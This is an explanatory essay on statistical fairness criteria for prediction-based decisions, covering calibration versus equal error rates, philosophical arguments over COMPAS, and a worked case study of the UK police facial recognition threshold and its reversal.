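The slope formula shows that group B is on a steeper part of its curve, but its TPR and FPR need not be lower, since the curves may have different shapes. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that the direction of every gap is certain under two conditions. The first is that each score means the same risk in both groups, and higher scores mean higher risk. The second, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that as the score rises, the share of one group with that score never falls relative to the other group's share. This likelihood ratio compares the two groups, whereas the one in Bayes' rule compares positive with negative cases.

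In the fraud check, dividing group A's share by group B's gives 0.44, 0.67, 2, 2 and 4 from the lowest score to the highest, so the property holds. Camp's theorem then implies that at any threshold that flags some people but not all, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share flagged, a higher TPR and a higher FPR. Its PPV and FOR are at least as high as the other group's. Every gap in the table of thresholds is zero or positive, as the theorem requires.

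At each score, fraudsters are the same fraction of claimants in both groups, so the ratio still rises when only fraudsters are compared, with values of 0.27, 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. Because each group's shares add up to 100%, a rising ratio must start below 1 and end above 1. Group A therefore has a larger share of its fraudsters above any threshold, which makes its TPR higher. The same argument applied to honest claimants shows that its FPR is higher too. PPV is at least as high in group A because its flagged claimants are more concentrated at the top scores.

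Camp also proves a minimum size for the gaps. At least one of these must be true:

- The false negative rate of the group with the lower base rate, divided by the other group's, is at least the ratio of the base rates. In the fraud check, that is 50 / 30, or 1.67.
- The FPR of the group with the higher base rate, divided by the other group's, is at least the ratio of the shares of negative cases. In the fraud check, that is 70 / 50, or 1.4.

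At a threshold of 0.9, only the FPR condition holds, with a ratio of 5.6. At the other three thresholds, both hold.

Camp checked the COMPAS scores, which are approximately calibrated, and found that the ratio of black to white defendants rose with the score. Given this pattern, the FPR had to be higher for black defendants and the false negative rate higher for white defendants, whichever cut-off ProPublica had used. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the ratio between the groups' false negative rates had to be at least about 1.31, and the ratio between their FPRs at least about 1.25. The actual ratios were 1.71 and 1.91, so the theorem explains the direction of the gaps but not their full size.

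According to Camp, earlier researchers found the same property in data on loans, police searches and law school admissions. The property can fail when a score is much less informative about the group with the higher base rate. Suppose the office gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and left group B's scores unchanged. A threshold of 0.7 would flag 38% of group B's fraudsters and nobody in group A, where fraud is more common. An auditor who finds a lower TPR or FPR in the group with the higher base rate, by more than sampling error, can therefore conclude that one of Camp's conditions has failed. The auditor should then check calibration and the distribution of scores in each group.

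## Deciding which rates should be equal

The benefits office could match TPR and FPR across its two groups, or PPV and FOR, but it can't match all four while the base rates differ. Choosing between the two pairs requires a moral argument about what the office owes the people it checks. Philosophers and lawyers have had this argument mainly over COMPAS. Some start from the position of a person flagged by mistake, and others from that of the official, who doesn't know which flags are mistakes.

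### The complaint of the honest claimant

An honest claimant in group A can point out that 36% of honest people in that group face an investigation, compared with 12.1% in group B. The office's flags are right slightly more often in group A, but that is no comfort to someone who has committed no fraud. Di Bello and O'Neil similarly argue that in criminal trials, equal protection requires everyone to face an equal risk of mistaken conviction (cited in Hellman 2020, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*).

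Hellman's own case for looking at error rates is based on the difference between belief and action. An official who knows the PPV knows how confident to be that a flagged claimant committed fraud, but still has to decide what to do. In one of Hellman's examples, a bat gets into a house and a doctor recommends rabies shots for the baby, even though infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages. Hellman considers equal PPV ill-suited as a measure of fairness because fairness usually concerns how people are treated.

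Hellman instead compares the ratio of FPR to the false negative rate in each group, and says there is "error ratio parity" when the ratios are equal. Airport security tolerates many false positives to avoid one false negative, since a wrong flag means a search and a miss could mean deaths. Criminal courts do the opposite, following the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying one of these standards to black people and the other to white people would plainly be discrimination. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. In the fraud check, it is 2.25 in group A and 0.27 in group B, as if the office applied the airport standard to group A and the criminal court standard to group B.

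Hellman then concedes that this appearance is misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, a court should free far more of them than usual, without changing its standard of proof. A court applies the same standard to two groups if it treats people alike when the evidence against them is equally strong. But a group's error rates also depend on how many of its members have much stronger or weaker evidence against them.

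### Infra-marginality

This problem is known as infra-marginality, and Ayres first discussed it in work on police practices. Marginal cases are those near the threshold, where a slightly different standard would change the decision. The other cases, called infra-marginal, affect the error rates but can't be used to tell where the threshold is. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that these cases make error rates differ whenever groups have different distributions of risk, even if the decision-maker knows everyone's true risk and applies one threshold to all.

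A gap in FPR may have little to do with how anyone is treated, because an office could remove it by checking more people who are unlikely to be flagged. Suppose the office in the fraud example extended its check to another 1,090 members of group A, all with a score of 0.1. It would flag none of them, and 981 of them would be honest. Group A's FPR would fall from 36% to 12.1%, the same as group B's, but the same 180 honest claimants would still be investigated on the same evidence.

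Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that comparing error rates between groups is a poor test for discrimination, and that equalising them is an even worse goal. To equalise them, an organisation often has to treat low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members of another as low-risk, which can harm people in both groups. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. If errors are equally harmful in both groups, this rule also minimises the total harm from errors.

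*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that a single threshold is not always best. A lender might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because diversity benefits all its students. In such cases, the organisation should aim directly at the result it wants. A later version of the paper gives a college admissions example in which several popular fairness measures would produce a class that was less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen directly for diversity and preparation.

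### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, tries to show that the honest claimant's complaint is mistaken, with the example of a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives go to papers that deserve an A.

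| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an A student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded him the same way and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. If the teacher had been harsher in section 1, giving 12 Bs of which 3 (25%) were wrong, only 15% of its A papers would have got a B. Filbert should then prefer section 2, even though its FPR is higher.

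Long generalises this into an argument. A higher FPR gives members of a group no reason to prefer being in the other group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint based on the FPR that the procedure is unfair. If nobody has such a complaint, a gap in FPR is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first step depends on what stays the same when Filbert imagines himself in section 1. If he would have written the same paper, changing sections makes no difference. But suppose section 2 had a bad tutor who taught able students to write papers that looked like B papers. In section 1, Filbert would have written a paper that looked better, so he has a reason to prefer that section. An honest member of group A has a similar reason if belonging to that group helped raise their score, for example because the group has suffered discrimination in employment.

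The 20% figure also reflects the teacher's position, since it is the chance that a B is wrong for someone who doesn't know what the paper deserves. A student who knows only that his paper deserves an A and that he is in section 2 should put his chance of a wrong grade at 40%. Long regards 20% as the true measure of the risk Filbert faced, but someone who takes the defendant's side in the COMPAS dispute can reasonably choose 40%.

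Long's other main argument is that equalising FPR would require treating people with the same risk differently. Suppose a court used COMPAS to give money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. To equalise FPR, it would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. Similarly, to bring group A's FPR down to 12.1% in the rent scheme, the office would have to withdraw its offer from 145 tenants in group A who would otherwise lose their homes and 119 who would not, and nobody in group B would benefit.

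This is a strong objection to requiring equal FPRs in every decision. It is much weaker against someone who first asks which mistakes hurt people, and would therefore compare TPRs in the rent scheme.

Long thinks that fairness requires calibration if errors are equally harmful for everyone. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for black defendants. If judges detained everyone with that score, the chance of a needless detention would be 20% for a white defendant and 40% for a black one. In effect, the judges would be unknowingly applying a lower threshold to black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a real case in which a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, because women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories. Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions therefore use separate tools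 for women and men.

Long allows that FPR can matter indirectly. If a community already has many people in needless detention, each further case may do more harm. That extra harm, not the FPR itself, would justify a higher threshold for the group. A large gap in FPR between groups is also a reason to check for miscalibration.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven proposed statistical measures that might be a requirement of fairness. Hedden describes an obviously fair algorithm and checks which measures it fails.

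Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then sent at random to room A or room B. A positive case is someone whose coin lands heads. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and flags anyone with a score above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better.

Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

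| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| FPR divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not apply, but every other figure in the table differs between the rooms. The gaps arise because room A's coins are further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. Nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, and Hedden concludes that a fair algorithm need not satisfy any of the measures that failed. Calibration is the only measure the example does not rule out as a requirement, because in either room 75% of people with a score of 0.75 would be positive cases.

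The example counts against equal PPV as much as against equal FPR, so it does not support Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, which relied on PPV. Hedden also argues only briefly for calibration itself, saying that without it the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group.

Hedden admits that rooms are very different from races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room A, and being in a room doesn't affect how a coin lands. But one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not always necessary for fairness. Hedden's conclusion also allows that gaps in error rates can be evidence that something else is wrong. And it applies only to predictions, so a court could still use a fair prediction unfairly.

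### Replies to the coin example

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) give the most direct reply in *People are not coins*. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times. A court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly, so it estimates the defendant's risk from the behaviour of other people with similar records. Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh that right. Hedden's example may therefore show only that equal error rates are unnecessary when a prediction uses no data about other people. Predictions that do use such data might still need some limit on the harm from misclassification, which a measure such as equalised odds could provide.

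This reply narrows Hedden's conclusion but gives only limited support to equalised odds. A right to be treated as an individual is a reason to object to any prediction based on other people, whichever group the person belongs to. It isn't obvious why giving two groups the same error rates would make up for violating that right. Hedden also gives a second version of the example, in which any calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts loan defaults, is used on applicants sent to the two rooms at random. The rooms could again have different error rates without anyone being treated unfairly because of their room, even if the algorithm had learned from other people's records.

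Another defence of equalised odds changes what counts as an error. On this view, whether someone qualifies for a decision must already be settled when the official makes it. If high risk justifies detention, a defendant whose true risk is 75% qualifies for it, even if that defendant would in fact have stayed out of trouble. In the coin example, the algorithm flags exactly those people whose true chance of heads is above 0.5. Under this definition its TPR is 100% and its FPR is zero in both rooms, so the example is no longer a counterexample.

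For fraud, the revised measure is the same as the ordinary one, because a claimant either has or has not committed fraud by the time the office runs its check, and the true chance is therefore always 0 or 1. A label giving that chance would allow perfect prediction, so nobody can build a version of the coin example for fraud. According to this defence, the gap in FPR is unfair to honest members of group A, however well calibrated the scores are.

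The revision makes the measure hard to use when the outcome is still in the future. Nobody can observe a defendant's true risk, so an auditor with records of later arrests can calculate the ordinary error rates but not the revised ones. The revised measure also usually conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. An office that adopted it would have to accept that scores with the same meaning in both groups can still produce unfair decisions.

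### Weak points in the case for calibration

Calibration is a weak safeguard, even for those who consider it necessary. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants and scores everyone by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and other applicants default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated. But the bank can use them to refuse reliable applicants who live in high-risk areas, much as banks did through redlining, which is illegal. A designer who leaves out useful information can cause the same problem unintentionally.

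Suppose the benefits office stopped collecting the information that separates members of group A with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and gave all 600 of them a score of 0.5. Because 300 of the 600 committed fraud, the scores would remain perfectly calibrated. But with the threshold still at 0.5, the office would also flag the 200 people who used to score 0.3, of whom 140 are honest. Group A's FPR would rise from 36% to 64%. An auditor who tested only calibration would miss this problem, but comparing FPRs as well would give them a reason to ask how the office calculates its scores.

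Infra-marginality can therefore explain a gap without justifying it. An office that uses this explanation should also be able to show that it has made a reasonable effort to tell honest people from fraudsters in both groups.

Everyone also belongs to more than one group. Scores that are calibrated for group A and for women might still overstate the risk of women in group A, so the same score would mean a lower risk for them than for other people. The office could test smaller groups, but only perfect predictions could be calibrated for every possible group, because a group of one person has a base rate of either 0 or 100%.

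In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration. People do not usually regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different. Hellman's example of an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's supports this doubt. No one can tell whether the exam is unfair to men without knowing whether its errors tend to raise or lower their marks. Long's example of a score of 8, by contrast, is clearly unfair because all its errors count against black defendants.

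### When differences in risk come from injustice

A single threshold treats people with the same risk alike, but some people may have a higher risk because of earlier injustice. If the records are biased, the scores will be wrong, and the first remedy is better data. Hellman discusses harder cases, in which the scores are right. Suppose that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts this against them makes no factual mistake, but it adds to a wrong they have already suffered. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". A tool that predicts reoffending from education would do the same to black defendants who left school early because their schools were bad.

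Unemployment or unstable housing may raise the scores of honest claimants as well as fraudsters. If discrimination has made these problems more common in group A, its honest members are more likely to be investigated partly because of how others have treated them. They can therefore reply to Long that they do have a reason to prefer being in group B.

When a group has a history of mistreatment, Hellman considers a large gap in error rates a reason to spend more on checking the data and to hesitate before using it, but does not conclude that the rates must be equal. Hellman also expects more accurate predictions to reduce the unfairness. Better evidence would help the honest members of both groups, whereas changing the thresholds mostly moves the burden from some people to others.

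Hedden would often look for a remedy outside the algorithm. A congestion charge costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income, but Hedden thinks a city would do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners than to exempt poorer drivers. Similarly, a government could respond to differences in risk with reparations or criminal justice reform, without changing the predictions. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also separates the fairness of a procedure from distributive justice.

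The other remedy may never come. Hedden acknowledges that reparations may be politically impossible and that a company selling a risk tool cannot change the tax system. Hedden accepts that in at least some such cases there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the methodology of algorithmic fairness must itself change from formal to substantive if algorithms are to promote justice.

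*Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, is liable to miss unfairness when a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, affects people's qualifications. If bad schools leave most members of one group unqualified for university, an admissions test could have the same error rates for both groups and still reject most of that group. Rejecting unqualified applicants does not count as an error, so the error rates would not reflect the effect of the bad schools.

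### How the answer depends on the decision

Several of these arguments seem to conflict because they concern different decisions. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* offers a principle that covers more than one kind of decision. Under this principle, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever group they belong to. To apply it, someone has to specify which features justify unequal outcomes and what the benefit or harm is.

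In the fraud check, honesty justifies being left alone, and the harm is an investigation. Honest people in both groups should then have the same chance of being investigated, and so should fraudsters, which is equalised odds. A poster on the principle, *Fair equality of chances*, shows that the principle leads to equal predictive values if the decision is the justification and the true outcome is the harm. Suppose a bank's approval of a loan justifies the borrower's position, and the harm is the damage that a default does to the borrower. Approved borrowers in both groups should then have the same chance of default. With default as the positive outcome, that means equal FOR.

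An honest person's complaint about being wrongly flagged carries the most weight when the decision is final and imposes a burden. If a court detains people because a tool flagged them, nobody corrects the false positives later, so a gap in FPR means that one group's harmless members lose their liberty more often. Even here, it matters whose interests count. Hellman discusses Huq's proposal to ask whether crime control does a minority group more good than harm, including members whom the tool never scores. In much violent crime, the victim and offender are of the same race, so false negatives can also harm the group with the higher FPR. Hellman thinks a fair comparison should cover only the people whom the tool scores.

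When a decision gives people a benefit, the TPR is the rate to compare. If the rent scheme raised group B's TPR from 55% to group A's 84%, it would help 87 more tenants who would otherwise lose their homes. To reach them, it would have to offer help to 290 of the 300 members of group B with a score of 0.3, while refusing the 200 members of group A with the same score. This may be acceptable if unnecessary help costs little. The 200 people refused in group A could still complain, since 60 of them will lose their homes.

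A fixed number of places changes the problem, because an offer to one person then means a refusal for another. Suppose the scheme has 400 places and fills them in order of score, choosing at random among people with the same score. Giving 65 of group A's places to group B would make the TPRs equal:

| | Highest scores first | Equal TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Places for group A | 300 | 235 |
| Places for group B | 100 | 165 |
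| TPR in group A | 50% | 41% |
| TPR in group B | 27% | 41% |
| Tenants at risk who get help | 330 | 327 |

Equality requires only a very small trade-off here, because 50 of the 65 places move between people with the same score of 0.7. An office could move those 50 without passing over anyone at higher risk. The other 15 move from members of group A with a score of 0.7 to members of group B with a score of 0.5.

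Long accepts equal chances when places are limited and officials know who is suitable. If 150 people are suitable for a trip and there is room for 120, a fair lottery gives each of them a 20% chance of missing out, whether they are men or women. Long denies that the same applies to predictions, because officials don't know who is suitable and must weigh the two kinds of error in each case. When places are scarce, however, the number of refusals is fixed, and officials mostly choose who is refused. If there are very few places, as in the city project, FOR is more informative than TPR.

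A later review can correct false positives but not false negatives, because it covers only the people whom the first check flagged. Suppose an investigator clears 90% of the honest claimants flagged by the fraud check and confirms all the flagged fraudsters. Then 3.6% of honest claimants in group A and 1.2% in group B would lose their benefits. The gap falls from 23.9 points to 2.4, although the ratio is still about three. The gap in TPR stays at 29 points. Unequal TPRs are therefore the greater concern in a first screen for disease, where a missed case can be fatal and a false alarm leads to another test. In a fraud check, the gap in FPR still matters if the investigation is itself a heavy burden.

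These conclusions assume that investigators actually review the flagged cases. If they approve every flag, the first screen is the final decision. Reviewers also need to know how far to trust a flag, as does a judge who receives a risk rating as advice. Equal PPV is useful to both reviewers and judges because, as Hellman argues, PPV concerns belief. It is especially useful if they do not know which group a person belongs to. An official who sees calibrated scores has less need for equal PPV.

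The table gives a starting point for each kind of decision. It assumes that the records are sound and that a positive case is someone with the problem the system is meant to detect.

| Kind of decision | Rate whose inequality does most harm | Strongest objection to equalising it |
|---|---|---|
| Final burden, such as detention | FPR | People with the same risk would be treated differently because of their group |
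| Benefit without a limit on places, such as help with rent | TPR | One group would get help at a level of risk at which the other is refused |
| Benefit with a fixed number of places | TPR, or FOR if places are very few | Some places would go to people at lower risk than those who lose them |
| First screen for disease, followed by further tests | TPR | More healthy people in one group would need follow-up tests |
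| First screen for wrongdoing, followed by an investigation | FPR, if the investigation is itself a burden | The rate depends on how many low-risk people the organisation screens, so a gap may not reflect unequal treatment |
| Rating given to an official who decides | PPV and FOR, or calibration if the official sees the score | Ratings can be equally reliable in both groups and still ignore information that would clear innocent people |
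| Approval that may harm the person approved, such as a loan | FOR | The lender might have to refuse people in one group whose risk it accepts in the other |

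## Moving a single threshold for everyone

An organisation that has decided which gap does the most harm can try to reduce it by moving the threshold that everyone shares. Two people with the same score still get the same decision, whatever their group. In the fraud check, if the office raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it would investigate 100 fewer honest claimants in group A and 50 fewer in group B, and the gap in FPR would fall from 23.9 points to 11. But it would also miss another 100 fraudsters in group A and 50 in group B, and the gap in FOR would grow from 2 points to 8.2.

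In 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold for a national facial recognition search that produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. They restored the old threshold about a month later.

### Testing the police face search

When police have a picture of someone they can't identify, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software from Cognitec scores each photograph for how closely it resembles the face in the picture. The search returns the highest-scoring photographs, leaving out any below the threshold. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), which sets out the position of the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

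Each case here is a search rather than a person. A search is positive if the person being searched for has a photograph in the database, and the system flags a search by returning at least one photograph. TPR is the share of positive searches in which the system returns the right photograph. FPR is the share of negative searches in which it returns any photograph.

The person directly affected by a false positive is someone in the database who looks like the person in the picture and may become a suspect. Most of the photographs returned show people of the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the picture, so a high FPR in searches for Black women is mainly a risk to other Black women.

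The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 reference images. Nearly all the reference images were custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

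With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But every search for someone who was not in the database would then return a list of wrong people, so FPR would be 100%. These are some of the rates with a threshold:

| Threshold | TPR, Asian | TPR, Black | TPR, white | FPR, Black women | FPR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
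| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 moved the disparity between ethnic groups from false positives to false negatives. At 0.8, the search found almost everyone it should have in every group, but false positives were more common in some groups than in others. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the TPR was 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

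Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 also changed which group was most affected. At 0.8, Black women had an FPR of 9.9% and Black men only 0.4%, but at 0.9 Black men had the lowest TPR, 83%. A lower TPR means more missed matches, which mainly harm the victims of the crime and anyone the offender harms later, whereas a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion. Someone mainly concerned about innocent people in the database would therefore prefer 0.9, even though it does not treat the groups equally.

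The threshold of 0.85 is a reasonable compromise on these figures. At that threshold, every combination of ethnic group and sex had an FPR of 1.2% or less and a TPR of at least 95%. The laboratory considered the differences in FPR too small to test for statistical significance.

The most striking figures are also imprecise. The 9.9% rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 15%. This interval is roughly twice as wide as it would be if each search had involved a different woman, because the 60 Black women in the test supplied about ten photographs each. The 0.1% rate for white women comes from about one false match in roughly 800 searches. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but one more false match among white women would have halved the ratio between the two rates.

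Real searches are also harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were generally clear and well posed, but many police pictures are not. The real database is about 100 times as large, so it contains more people who happen to look like the person in the picture. Police should therefore expect more false positives at any threshold than the test produced, and more misses when the picture is poor.

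### How much a returned list is worth

An officer who receives a list of possible matches needs to know how likely it is that the person is in the database at all. That depends on how often police search for people who are in it. If they are in it for 10% of searches, the prior odds are 1 to 9. At a threshold of 0.8, the TPR is 99.4% for Black women and 98.6% for white women, so Bayes' rule gives:

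- Black women: 0.1 × 99.4 / (0.1 × 99.4 + 0.9 × 9.9) = 53%
- White women: 0.1 × 98.6 / (0.1 × 98.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 99%

Almost half the lists for Black women would therefore contain only wrong people, compared with about one in 100 for white women. Since a list may include several people, the probability that any one of them is the right person can be lower than the probability that the list includes the right person.

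The 10% is only an assumption, but the gap remains under others:

| Share of searches for someone in the database | Black women, threshold 0.8 | White women, threshold 0.8 | Black women, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 95% | 63% |
| 10% | 53% | 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% | 99% |

The share could also differ between the groups, for example if police hold photographs of a larger fraction of the Black women they search for. But if the share were 10% for white women, it would have to be about 92% for Black women to make lists equally reliable for both.

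A given COMPAS score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants, and the gap in FPR arose largely because base rates differed. In the face search, however, the same score means different things for Black and white women. If the highest score in a search is between 0.80 and 0.85, then under the 10% assumption the right person is in the database about 2% of the time when police are looking for a Black woman, and about 67% of the time when they are looking for a white woman. The 67% figure is rough because it depends on that single false match, but with five times as many false matches it would still be 29%.

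The main argument for a single threshold is that it treats people alike when the evidence against them is equally strong. On these figures, a single threshold of 0.8 does not do that, because it lets police act on much weaker evidence against Black women. Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to equalising error rates assumes that scores measure everyone's risk accurately, so it has little force here.

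### Why ratios grow as differences shrink

As in the fraud check, a stricter threshold can shrink the gap in FPR in percentage points but increase it as a ratio. This happened between Black and white women:

| Threshold | Difference in FPR | Ratio of FPRs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 56.7 points | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 35.3 points | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.8 points | 99 |

The ratio grows whenever a stricter threshold removes a larger fraction of the false positives in the group that already had fewer. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75 removed 79% of the false positives for white women and 46% of those for Black women. The ratio grew even though both groups were better off and Black women avoided more false positives per 100 searches (33, compared with 12 for white women).

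Raising a single threshold often shrinks the difference between two groups' FPRs but increases their ratio when one group's scores are higher overall and the threshold is near the top of the range. Suppose the scores of negative cases follow a bell curve in both groups, with the second group's average one standard deviation higher. A threshold one standard deviation above the first group's average gives FPRs of 16% and 50%, a difference of 34 points and a ratio of about 3. At three standard deviations above that average, the FPRs are 0.13% and 2.3%, a difference of about 2 points and a ratio of 17. As the threshold rises further, the difference approaches zero and the ratio keeps growing.

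The difference between two groups' error rates is the better guide to how many more people in one group suffer an error. In 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, Black women would have 567 more false positives than white women at a threshold of 0.7, and 98 more at 0.8. The ratio between the rates shows how unevenly the remaining errors fall, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a finding that a leading system's false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The two rates could be 36% and 0.1%, or 0.036% and 0.0001%. An audit should report both groups' rates and the number of people affected.

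The laboratory found a similar pattern when it calculated whose photographs would appear first in false matches. In one calculation, it assumed that police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, so 69% of searches were for white men, 7% for Asian men and 1% for Black women.

| | No threshold | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that return someone | 100% | 13% |
| Share of top matches who are white men | 47% | 29% |
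| Share who are Asian men | 19% | 27% |
| Share who are Black women | 4% | 9% |

With the threshold, Asian men would appear first in about 3.5 of every 100 searches instead of 19, although their share of the false matches would rise. The calculation covers only searches for people who are not in the database, and the test database held equal numbers from each group, so the shares in real searches will differ. The calculation still shows that the number of false matches in a group depends on whom police search for as well as on the software. According to the laboratory, the choice of searches can sometimes have the larger effect.

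### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across forces, ordered a higher threshold, according to council documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

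The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the search returns a match in over 99% of cases where the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the TPR was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99% at 0.8, so the current threshold is probably about 0.8 or lower.

The importance of the fall from 56% to 14% depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. The table shows two possibilities per 100 searches, both assuming no false positives at the higher threshold. In the first, the TPR falls from 99% to 92%, as it did in the laboratory between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. In the second, police pictures are much worse than the test photographs, and the TPR falls from 90% to 30%.

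| Per 100 searches | Clear pictures | Poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for someone in the database | 15 | 47 |
| Old threshold: lists with the right person | 15 | 42 |
| Old threshold: lists with only wrong people | 41 | 14 |
| Higher threshold: lists with the right person | 14 | 14 |
| Correct matches lost | 1 | 28 |

Both possibilities produce exactly the fall the council recorded. In the first, almost all the leads that forces lost were false, and in the second, forces lost two thirds of their correct matches. To find out which is closer to the truth, the council could have checked a random sample of the searches that returned a list only at the old threshold, to see how many led police to the right person.

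In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database defended the reversal as a difficult decision made to protect the public. The council had also reissued its training and guidance. The Home Office likewise relies on human checks. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both compare the faces. Officers are supposed to treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for corroboration before they act. In the Home Office's view, the bias appears only "in a limited set of circumstances".

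Critics doubt that this is enough. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said forces had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Charlie Whelton of the campaign group Liberty asked in the Morning Star how many people of colour the searches had falsely identified, and with what consequences. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

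Human checks can reduce false matches without making them equally common in each group. Suppose operators reject 90% of the lists that contain only wrong people and accept all the others. With the earlier 10% assumption and a threshold of 0.8, about 8% of the lists they accept for Black women would still be wrong, compared with 0.1% for white women. To make these rates equal, operators would have to catch a larger share of the errors for Black women. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show whether operators do this. The task is hard because the software has already picked out the people who look most like the person being searched for.

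The police inspectorate later found weaknesses in these checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted without looking for enough other evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. This weakens the case for the lower threshold, which depended on officers catching the errors it let through.

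The reversal also received little outside scrutiny. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to their answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about it only in late November 2025. The deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

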